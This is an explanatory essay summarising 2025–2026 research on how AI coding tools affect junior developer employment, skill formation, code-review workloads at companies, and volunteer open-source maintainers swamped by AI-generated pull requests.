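*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* summarises the researchers' August 2026 update. In June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was about 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. It came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not losing more of them. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

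The 19% is the decline in exposed occupations relative to the others, not the share of jobs that disappeared. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a 19% relative decline. About half of the gap is due to growth in the other occupations.

The data cover many occupations besides programming. For developers alone, Sivan, who writes a newsletter about AI, cites the Stanford team's 2025 finding that employment of those aged 22 to 25 fell by 20% between October 2022 and July 2025. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) puts unemployment among recent computing graduates at around 7.1%. Graduates in philosophy and art history were more likely to have jobs.

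### AI or the business cycle

The fall in hiring could have little to do with AI. Firms hired heavily during the pandemic, when so much moved online, and then stopped. Hollingsworth and Forster report that software job postings on Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. They also attribute part of the unemployment to the many students who chose computing during the boom. Rising interest rates made it more expensive for firms to expand, and it is easy to stop hiring beginners.

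In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that interest rates affect employment overall but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more in occupations exposed to AI. Their August update adds that the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked. By November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations had already lost the relative advantage they gained in the pandemic, so the later fall took them below their pre-pandemic position. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

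This last check is good evidence that the pattern isn't just a technology slump. But it excludes software developers, the group that matters here. AI could explain most of the gap for other young workers while the end of the hiring boom explains most of it for programmers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and give several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring also depend more on the statistical method. I think AI probably contributed to the fall in junior developer jobs, but nobody knows how much of it AI caused.

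Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, suggests another way AI could hurt beginners. Employers used to judge applicants partly by their code, but AI makes it easy for anyone to produce code that looks competent. Ye studied developers who contribute to US public companies' open-source projects. Among the less experienced, those whose programming languages AI handles best became more likely to change employers after Copilot's launch. Of those who moved, the ones with more innovative projects tended to get promotions, while those who mainly wrote code tended to move to lower positions. If Ye is right, firms may be turning away competent beginners because they can't identify them.

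### Student numbers

The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) has the newest US figures. In autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programmes from a year earlier. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports falls over two years of 18% for undergraduates and 27% for graduate students.

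Students may be avoiding computing because they expect AI to take the jobs, but the graduate figures have other causes too. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide* (2026) also mentions affordability and new limits on federal loans for graduate students. Computing is doing worse than most subjects, but the number of new full-time graduate students fell by about 10% across science, engineering and health between 2024 and 2025 (Quinn, 2026, *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*).

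The fall also follows a long boom. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, for example, the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024 (MarketWatch, 2026). It then dropped to 555, still nearly twice the 2015 number.

Most undergraduates who started in autumn 2026 won't graduate until around 2030, but the number of computer science graduates has already begun to fall at some universities. Stanford awarded almost 14% fewer bachelor's degrees in the subject in 2026 than in 2025, according to *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford* (Bensen, 2026).

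### When AI writes the code

The number of competent engineers also depends on how much people learn from their work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, and a random half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution. They all then took a quiz without AI.

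The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about 15% of the total, though the paper gives 17%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The AI group was not significantly faster.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant.

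| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
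| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked for explanations did far better than those who only wanted working code. But the groups were very small, and participants chose how to use the AI, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions.

More than half of the participants in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* had been coding for at least seven years. The paper is still often cited as evidence about beginners, and The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes the participants as mostly junior. The experiment shows that programmers with some experience learn less about an unfamiliar tool in their first hour if an AI helps them. It didn't test whether they would catch up after a month.

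*More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, measured how well people understood code they had just written. The 69 participants were students, researchers and professional developers, and each did one task with AI and another without it. The median participant completed 84% of the task with AI and 35% without it. But when asked questions about their own code, the median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without it.

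The loss varied a lot. Undergraduates did about equally well with or without AI, possibly because their tasks left few design choices to ask about. Master's students who had to write a set of tests answered an average of 55% of the questions correctly with AI and 93% without. After accounting for differences between people and tasks, AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points, a small loss given that people using it completed more than twice as much of the task.

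Both experiments mostly involved assistants that people had to ask for help. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent that edits code directly. They asked 54 computing students to build a browser game, either with the agent or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students who used the agent built better games faster but understood their own code much less.

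With the agent, students who knew little about web programming wrote code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but they understood it less. This supports Ye's idea that code has become a poor guide to its author's ability. However, students who used the agent were not clearly worse at predicting what would happen if a piece of code changed, which is closer to what a reviewer does than remembering function names.

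All three experiments tested people within a couple of hours. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that we have plenty of data on how people use expertise but very little on how they acquire it. Nobody has followed programmers for years to see whether those who rely on AI become worse engineers.

### When AI teaches

Other experiments have found that AI improves learning. The largest, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covered 7,200 students in courses such as statistics, machine learning and data analysis. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, including tutors that asked questions before giving answers and simulations in which the AI played a client. The researchers randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or a term later.

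Students took exams without AI, and classes with the tools improved by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations more than classes without them. A gain of 0.3 would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 62% of it. The true effect could be much smaller, since the margin of error for the class-level estimate runs from 0.02 to 0.51. The courses didn't teach programming, but they are similar enough to make it plausible that a well-designed AI tutor would help people learn to program.

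In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 770 pupils at ten high schools in Taipei who took a five-month Python course. All of them had an AI tutor that tended not to give answers. For a random half, software also chose each practice problem to match the pupil's progress, and this group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI. Since both groups had the tutor, the trial shows that the design of AI teaching affects how much pupils learn, but not that they learn more with AI than without it.

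AI tutors also compare well with human ones. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an exam for admission to US graduate schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that 165 British pupils learned maths at least as well from an AI tutor as from human tutors, although a human expert checked each of the AI's messages before pupils saw it.

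The two sets of results are consistent if learning depends on whether students do the thinking themselves. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such experiments, describes a trial in which Turkish high-school students practised maths with either ordinary GPT-4 or a version set up as a tutor that withheld answers. On a later exam without AI, the ordinary GPT-4 group scored 0.19 standard deviations below students who had practised without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as those students. But withholding answers doesn't guarantee better learning. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) summarises an experiment in which programming students did better on an exercise with either a tutor of this kind or an ordinary chatbot, but didn't learn more with either.

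Developers at work have deadlines and mostly use tools designed to finish the task. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that when they program with AI, they read less documentation, step through code less often to find errors, discuss problems less with colleagues, get less feedback on their code, and learn fewer new languages. These are self-reports, but they suggest that good AI teaching won't reach working programmers unless they or their employers make time for it.

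### Fewer juniors now, fewer seniors later

Many people worry that firms are hiring too few junior engineers today, which will cause a shortage of senior engineers later. Juniors learn to judge code by writing it, breaking it and being corrected by someone more experienced. If AI does the simple tasks that firms used to give juniors, each firm can save money by hiring fewer of them and hope to recruit seniors whom other firms have trained, but this fails if every firm does the same. The Next Web distinguishes deskilling, in which experts get worse because they stop practising, from "never-skilling", in which beginners never become good.

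How soon a shortage would appear depends on how many people enter and leave the profession. Suppose there are 1,000 competent engineers, 40 retire each year, and 60 juniors become competent each year after eight years of work. The total grows by 20 a year. If firms cut junior hiring by 20%, the total keeps growing at that rate for eight years, and then only 48 juniors become competent each year and growth slows to 8 a year. If a quarter of those 48 never become competent because they relied too much on AI, only 36 join each year and the total shrinks by 4 a year.

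These numbers are invented, but they show that the recent fall in hiring has probably not yet reduced the number of competent engineers. In this example, even doubling the number of juniors who become competent each year would make the total grow by only 8% a year, while the number of commits on GitHub grew 2.7 times in a single year. In the short run, more training can't keep up with the growth in code.

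*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports a survey of about 116 people. Between 10% and 13% of respondents with up to seven years' experience said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, compared with half of those with eight to 15 years' experience. If experience makes people careful, today's juniors will become careful reviewers too. But everyone in the more experienced group learned to program before AI could write much code, so the habit may come from how they learned, in which case it could disappear as they retire. One survey isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

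AI could train junior developers faster than senior colleagues have. The tutoring experiments make this credible, but they took place in schools and universities, where students knew they would have to pass an exam without AI. Junior developers have no such exam and usually get credit for finished work.

Another reply is that AI brings other people into programming. Managers who used to be engineers can write code again between meetings, and in Murphy-Hill and colleagues' study at Microsoft they gained more from agents than mid-level engineers did. Many already know how to judge a code change, so they could start reviewing immediately, but their numbers are limited and they have other work. Experts in other fields are a much larger group, but an accountant who can tell that a program calculates tax wrongly probably can't tell that it exposes customers' data.

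Small firms may also take on some of the juniors that technology companies no longer want. Hollingsworth and Forster describe a graduate whom a civil engineering firm hired to promote the use of AI, and universities told them that most graduates eventually find jobs. Such jobs keep people in the profession, but a firm's only programmer has nobody to learn from.

The skills that make an engineer competent may also change. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because they expect remembering exact syntax to matter less. If AI handles such details, juniors could spend more time learning to design systems and spot bad decisions, and might become competent reviewers sooner.

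But Brynjolfsson and colleagues' employment data suggest that these skills are hard to learn from books. Employment has fallen for young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down and teach formally, and risen for experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge people gain through practice and mentoring. Judging whether a change fits a large system relies mostly on the second kind of knowledge, which most engineers have acquired in junior jobs and the code reviews that come with them.

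## How do reviewers inside companies cope?

Companies can't train many more competent engineers in a few months. When AI multiplies the number of pull requests, they can move people from writing code to reviewing it, or merge more code that people have barely read. Two studies of company records found different mixes of these responses. At a company that told its developers to double their output, careful human review became much rarer. Across hundreds of other firms, reviews took longer and reviewers sent more code back.

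### A company that set out to double its output

The company in He and colleagues' study sells customer-support software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed them a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use, so its results are probably better than most firms could expect. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

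Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers who were active in both periods increased their output by about the same factor, so the rise didn't come from a change in staff.

Developers raised their output by about 12% when they started using AI and by about another 31% as they used it more, compared with colleagues who weren't using it in the same months. Together, these gains multiplied their output by roughly 1.5. The rest of the company's increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, including people with no recorded AI use. AI may have caused some of that too, since about a third of these supposed non-users had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09.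 Even the lower figure is uncertain, because another method suggests that output rose to only 1.2 times its earlier level or less in the months after adoption.

He and colleagues found that pull requests got larger, even though a target based on counting them invites people to split their work. The median grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. So they did produce more code, though these checks don't measure whether it was worth having. Spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

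The gains were similar at most levels of seniority. Starting to use AI raised output by 27% for engineers below senior level, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for staff engineers, the level above senior. The differences among these three groups could be due to chance. Managers' output rose by 86%, probably because many had written little code before.

Gains varied more with the age of the code. Developers gained 44% in repositories (stores of code and its history) created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so the researchers can't tell whether age itself makes the difference. But the result fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed down developers working on large, mature projects.

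### Who reads the extra code

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were opening them, while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment written by a person fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share checked by an AI reviewer rose from about 19% to about 84%.

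These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was growing fast. The table converts them to counts per 100 pull requests the company had at the start. The counts are rough, since the researchers may not have measured the volume and the shares over exactly the same months.

| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
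| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but there were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer commented on about the same number. In the monthly records, too, the typical reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful reading, and the extra code got a quick approval or no human reader.

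A silent approval isn't always a careless one. The reviewer may have read every line and found nothing to change, especially if an AI reviewer had already caught the small mistakes. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about nine times, and that is hard to explain away. If low-quality output means code that no competent engineer has checked, this is the clearest evidence so far that it is growing quickly. (AI reviewers had checked most of this code by the end.)

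After the goal, pull requests with the company's AI label also took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

The company's delays shrank in early 2026 because it put fewer changes through careful review, not because reviewers became faster. It also began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval. At the worst point, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours, and this threshold then fell. Among pull requests with written human comments, the threshold was 63 hours before the surge, peaked at about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026.

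### What the reverts can't show

Despite all this, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Each developer's reverts still rose about 1.4 times, while their pull requests rose 1.8 times, so the smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that the company lost nothing by having people read less.

Pull requests with the AI label were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts, which undo earlier changes. The study doesn't match each revert with the change it undid, so it doesn't show whether developers undid AI-written code less often.

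The researchers also checked whether pull request authors soon had to fix their own AI-written code. Within a week of merging an AI-labelled pull request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The test is imprecise because authors opened a bug fix within a week of about 45% of all pull requests, and the data don't show whether the fix touched the same code. It also misses fixes made by colleagues.

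Bug fixes grew faster than other work. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, which implies that their share of all pull requests grew from about 14% to about 20%. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones, but He and colleagues can't tell which without the company's issue tracker. Part of the rise may not be real, because the researchers identified bug fixes mainly by their titles, and AI writes clearer titles than people do.

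Counting reverts also misses undiscovered defects and poor maintainability, and a company that reads less of its code may discover fewer defects. A team may prefer to patch a bad change instead of reverting it when an agent can write the fix in minutes. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

### Firms whose reviewers slowed down

Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, studied a much larger group of companies in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026). They used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The August 2026 version of the paper covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as commits and task updates, up to March 2026. It compares firms that adopted AI tools at different times, so its estimates cover everyone at a firm, including people who barely used the tools.

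Chen and Stratton measured finished work with Jira, a program in which teams list their tasks. A task counts as resolved once its code is in use. In the August version, firms that adopted coding agents wrote 30% more lines of code, but the rise in resolved tasks was small enough to be due to chance. The data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Firms might have been finishing bigger tasks, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task should take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

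These results led to headlines such as Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). But the economists revised the paper in November with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the new results, which cover 655 firms. The table compares the two versions. Its August review figures come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the paper.

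| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved tasks | No significant rise | +14%, borderline |
| Time in review | +49% | +56% until approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

We can no longer assume that agents produce no extra finished work, but resolved tasks have still risen only about a third as much as lines of code.

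These firms responded to the load by putting more labour into review. According to Woodruff, the November version estimates that review labour rose by 43.4% while coding labour fell by 22.7%. The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most teams end up approving AI code without really reading it, but he withdrew the claim after seeing these results. He now thinks the longer queue shows review working as it should, because people are catching weak code and sending it back.

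He cautions that firms paying for software to track their engineering are probably better organised than most, and that the paper has no data on outages.

Reviewers who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the data, compared with the 17.2% expected if firms had picked reviewers at random. Firms therefore can't add much review capacity by hiring, since even skilled new engineers need time to learn the system.

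### Whether the drafts got worse

The August version reports that reviewers asked for changes on about 13% of pull requests before firms adopted agents and about 25% afterwards, a result that He and colleagues did not find. The pull requests hadn't become significantly bigger. If AI had only increased the number of pull requests, they would have waited longer for review, but reviewers would have had no obvious reason to send back a larger share.

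Suppose reviewers at a firm get 100 pull requests, send back 13 and accept 87 without changes. After the firm adopts agents, they get 123, send back 31 and accept 92 without changes. Pull requests have risen 23%, but the number accepted without changes has risen only about 6%. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it shows how a drop in the quality of drafts could cancel most of the gain in output.

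Another possible explanation is that reviewers became stricter without the drafts getting worse. This could have happened if many firms brought in rules like the new one a junior engineer described to Chen and Stratton, which required senior engineers to approve AI code because AI-written commits had caused outages.

AI reviewers may also explain much of the rise in comments. They wrote 23.3% of review comments by March 2026, according to Pipeline Mag. For every 100 comments before adoption, there were 135 afterwards. If AI reviewers wrote almost none before and the count includes their comments, they wrote about 31 of the 135 and people wrote 104, so people were commenting on each pull request about as much as before. This wouldn't explain the rise in requests for changes unless AI reviewers made many of those too.

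At the company that set out to double its output, AI-labelled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others but went through no more rounds of review. This is weak evidence that the AI drafts were as good, because reviewers there approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and a reviewer who does that doesn't ask for another round, however weak the draft. AI reviewers also checked most of the code, and the study counts only human comments, so its count leaves out any fault that an AI reviewer caught first. Among the firms in the Harvard study, AI reviewers appeared on 10.8% of pull requests, and people had to catch nearly everything.

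The two studies also covered very different amounts of growth. In the August version, pull requests rose by 23% and the share of workers doing reviews rose by 14%, so pull requests per reviewer rose by only about 8%. People can absorb that by spending a little longer on reviews. The company in the other study had to absorb a doubling. If AI output keeps growing, more firms may face a similar increase.

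Companies will also have a strong financial reason to shorten reviews. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off, much as the weak-link model would predict. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Woodruff worries that managers will pursue the larger increase by letting software approve more changes automatically, because on a dashboard this looks the same as careful review done faster.

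### Vendors' figures

Companies that sell tools to engineering managers publish their own numbers, some of them far more dramatic. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* gives results from Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. The table compares these figures with the two academic studies and Jellyfish's results for its own engineers.

| Source | Commercial interest | Review time | Defects |
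|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | None; the company only supplied data | 20% longer for AI-labelled pull requests | Reverts a slightly smaller share |
| Chen and Stratton | Data from Jellyfish | 49% to 56% longer | No significant change in bug reports |
| Faros | Sells engineering measurement | Median 441.5% longer | 242.7% more incidents per pull request |
| Jellyfish | Sells engineering measurement | Longer | 20% fewer bugs per developer |

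In the Faros data, the median review time rose to more than five times its earlier level, while the average about doubled. That can happen if quick reviews become much slower while the longest ones change less. The average still rose more than in the Harvard study, but the gap is much smaller than it is with the median.

The incident figure is harder to reconcile with the other studies, which found no rise in bug reports or in the share of reverts. Incidents are outages and similar failures, and they could rise without either measure changing. But the figure comes from a firm that sells measurement and benefits when managers believe a crisis is missing from their existing numbers, so it needs independent support.

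Osmani finds the 31.3% rise in merges without any review the hardest result to dismiss, because no one decided that it should happen. The independent evidence is at least as worrying. At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests without human review nearly tripled, though AI reviewers checked many of them.

Jellyfish has an interest in good news about AI tools, since its customers want to see a return on the ones they buy. In an article about an early version of Chen and Stratton's paper, which covered 500 companies, Jellyfish said that code quality didn't seem to be suffering and that pull requests were moving faster. Later versions of the paper found much slower reviews after firms adopted agents. The earlier data may have mostly captured autocomplete and other assistants, which had small effects on output. Chen and Stratton say that Jellyfish checked their manuscript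 only for proprietary information, and their funding came from elsewhere.

Jellyfish also reports that its own developers more than doubled their output after they started using an AI reviewer called Bugbot, and that reviewers requested 39% fewer changes. But Bugbot users' pull requests were 82% smaller than those of developers who didn't use it. If both groups' pull requests were originally the same size, twice as many pull requests at 18% of that size would contain only about a third as much code. Small pull requests also give reviewers less to object to. The company may well have benefited from making changes easier to read, but these figures don't show that it produced more software.

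### Tired reviewers and absent authors

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers at a large multinational software company about the extra load. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had unusually heavy review loads. In July and August 2026 they emailed a survey to 28,130 people who had recently commented on the company's code, and got 2,590 usable responses (about 9%). Because the response rate was low, overloaded reviewers may again be over-represented.

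Fifty-six percent of respondents said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, while 22% said it had become easier. The table shows how often they ran into particular problems compared with before. Between 242 and 317 people answered each of these questions.

| Problem | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
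| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The pull request lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

AI has improved some parts of reviewing. Agents write descriptions that people used to skip, and 71% of respondents said their reviews now focus more on design and purpose. But 56% said reviewing drained them more than it used to, while 24% disagreed. 53% had less patience and focus for it.

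Several interviewees complained about authors who hadn't read their own code. One asked an author why a change worked a certain way and was told that the AI had done it and the author had left it like that. Another spent a long time guiding an agent with comments that the author passed along to it, but the agent still couldn't make the change properly. In these cases the reviewer is the first person to read the code and does part of the author's job.

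Reviewers used to read a reliable colleague's work more lightly than a newcomer's, but a colleague's record is a poor guide if an agent wrote the code and nobody knows how closely the colleague checked it. One interviewee now gives every pull request the scrutiny an intern's code would get. Reviewing therefore takes more work even if AI code is no worse on average.

Another interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would almost always have broken how people view their email. The team realised this only after merging it.

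The load may also slow the training of new engineers, who learn partly from reviewers' corrections. In the survey, 62% of respondents said reviews felt less like an opportunity to mentor the author, and 19% disagreed. One senior engineer felt like "just a pass through back to these LLMs". Half found reviews less useful for learning new coding approaches, and 28% disagreed. The survey measured how reviewers felt, so it doesn't show whether new engineers learned less.

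Interviewees said that code authors now ignore comments and repeat mistakes more often, while survey respondents reported that both had become slightly less common. Newman and colleagues suggest that the interviewees were more negative because they were recruited for their heavy review loads and because some of them work on old code that AI handles badly. A company-wide average can therefore look tolerable even when a few experienced reviewers are overwhelmed.

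Most respondents (82%) had used AI to help them review code. They found it slightly harder to keep up than those who hadn't. This is most likely because overloaded people turn to AI, but the result is no evidence that AI reviewing has solved the problem of volume.

### What reviewers think helps

Newman and colleagues also asked which remedies, apart from AI reviewing, reviewers had used or seen, and which two had helped most. The table lists eight of the fourteen remedies.

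| Remedy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own code first | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers what the author intended | 36% | 26% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Have managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Require a pull request to be ready before review | 41% | 15% |
| Block pull requests that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
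| Assign more people or hours to reviewing | 31% | 11% |
| Run training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |

The two most popular remedies put work back on the code's author. This makes sense when competent reviewers are scarce, because it adds a reader without requiring another engineer. But it depends on the author being able to judge the code, which novices often can't.

Few people rated assigning more people or hours to code review among the most helpful remedies, possibly because most reviews in the Harvard data need someone who already knows the code. The ranking also depends on how common each remedy is. Only 12% of respondents had seen training sessions, so it is impressive that 10% rated them highly. These ratings are opinions, and the study didn't test whether any remedy reduced defects.

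In the same survey, 57% of reviewers said they now concentrate on selected parts of a pull request, 36% decide how closely to read based on the risk, and 34% spend more time reviewing. Reading selectively can work well if reviewers can identify the risky parts, but a change that looks routine can contain an error like the one in the email fix.

Some companies have gone much further. Newman and colleagues cite StrongDM, a software firm that instructs its agents that humans must not review code. The researchers recommend that companies decide in advance which kinds of change can skip human review, keep a record of the code that nobody has read, and set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly. The company they studied had a target only for merged pull requests, which kept increasing while human review became rarer.

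## How do volunteer maintainers of open-source software cope?

An employer can require developers to read their own code before a colleague has to. Open-source maintainers have little power to require this, because on most projects anyone can open a pull request, and many who do are strangers. Many maintainers are also volunteers, so they can't hire extra reviewers.

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, measured how the preview version of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool, changed the division of work in open-source projects that Microsoft owns. A limited group could try the preview from June 2021, and it officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared projects written mainly in those languages with projects in seven others, such as Java and C++, over the year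 before the preview and the year after. They counted the quarter of contributors with the most commits in the first year as core and the rest as peripheral.

One study reports that peripheral contributors made 43.5% more commits after Copilot arrived, while core contributors made 19% fewer and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. The 43.5% seems to cover only the least active quarter of contributors, and the estimate for all peripheral contributors works out at about 15%. Pull request authors also had to add about 2.4% more commits after submitting, which suggests that first drafts got slightly worse.

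This fits the worry that AI lets less involved people write more code while the most competent ones spend their time checking it. But the extra reviewing is too small to explain the drop in commits. Before Copilot, core contributors averaged 166 reviews and 976 commits a year. Xu and colleagues calculate that after Copilot, each did about 10 more reviews and made 164 fewer commits a year, and 10 reviews normally take much less time than 164 commits.

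Part of the drop may be a statistical effect. Someone who makes 1,000 commits in an unusually busy year will probably make fewer the next year, and someone who makes five will probably make more, with or without AI. Comparing core contributors in the supported and unsupported languages would remove this effect, but the paper's equation for contributors doesn't include that comparison. The study also can't identify who used Copilot. So this is weak evidence, and it concerns an autocomplete tool from 2021, whereas a contributor can now have an agent write a whole pull request without reading any of it.

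### When a change takes longer to read than to write

Suppose a contributor once needed five hours to fix a bug in an unfamiliar project, and a maintainer needed half an hour to review the fix. The contributor did ten times as much work as the maintainer. If the contributor now spends two minutes prompting an agent to write the fix, and the review still takes half an hour, the maintainer does fifteen times as much work as the contributor.

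The effort of contributing used to help maintainers, though nobody had designed it to. In the days of mailing lists, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, people had to learn how a project worked, format their change correctly and explain why it mattered. This didn't guarantee good code, but most people who went to the trouble cared about the project, so a maintainer could assume that a stranger's pull request was worth some attention before reading it.

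That effort also kept people out, including some who would have been good contributors, and many projects worked to make contributing easier long before AI did. Making it easier can be good for a project, but it causes trouble when reviewing doesn't get easier too, because maintainers then have to read everything to find the serious contributors.

Individual contributors have little reason to hold back. If a pull request succeeds, its author gets the credit or the bug fix they wanted, while the maintainers pay for the review either way. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose discuss a second paper by Baltes and colleagues, who studied posts about "AI slop", that treats this as a tragedy of the commons, in which people wear out a shared resource because each of them gains from using it. Here the resource is maintainers' attention. (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified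 AI Slop Pull Requests*, also did their own counting, and their results come later in this section.)

Reviews also used to help projects find future maintainers, because a newcomer who got good feedback might stay and eventually help run the project. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, writes that new contributors once came first in the review queue because projects needed people to write code. Now many of them reply to review comments within minutes, with what looks like unedited AI output. Lamb doubts that either side learns from these exchanges, and could iterate on AI code without a contributor in between.

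### Apache DataFusion

Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source data query engine that other programs build on. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled.

*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes one account that opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Reviewing them would take a maintainer six hours at half an hour each. Several accounts had sent pull requests to more than 20 projects within 30 days, and some had opened over 500 in total. Lamb thinks most of these people mean well. Someone who tells an agent to find and fix bugs in open-source software may believe they are helping.

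The maintainers now allow contributors without write access (permission to change the project directly) only three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts. A contributor who wants to open a fourth has to decide which one matters most, and maintainers learn something about the contributor's priorities from that choice. The project also asks AI agents not to open pull requests without meaningful human oversight. A script identifies authors who send large numbers of pull requests, and maintainers close those requests much sooner if nobody answers the review comments or the answers are plainly unedited AI text.

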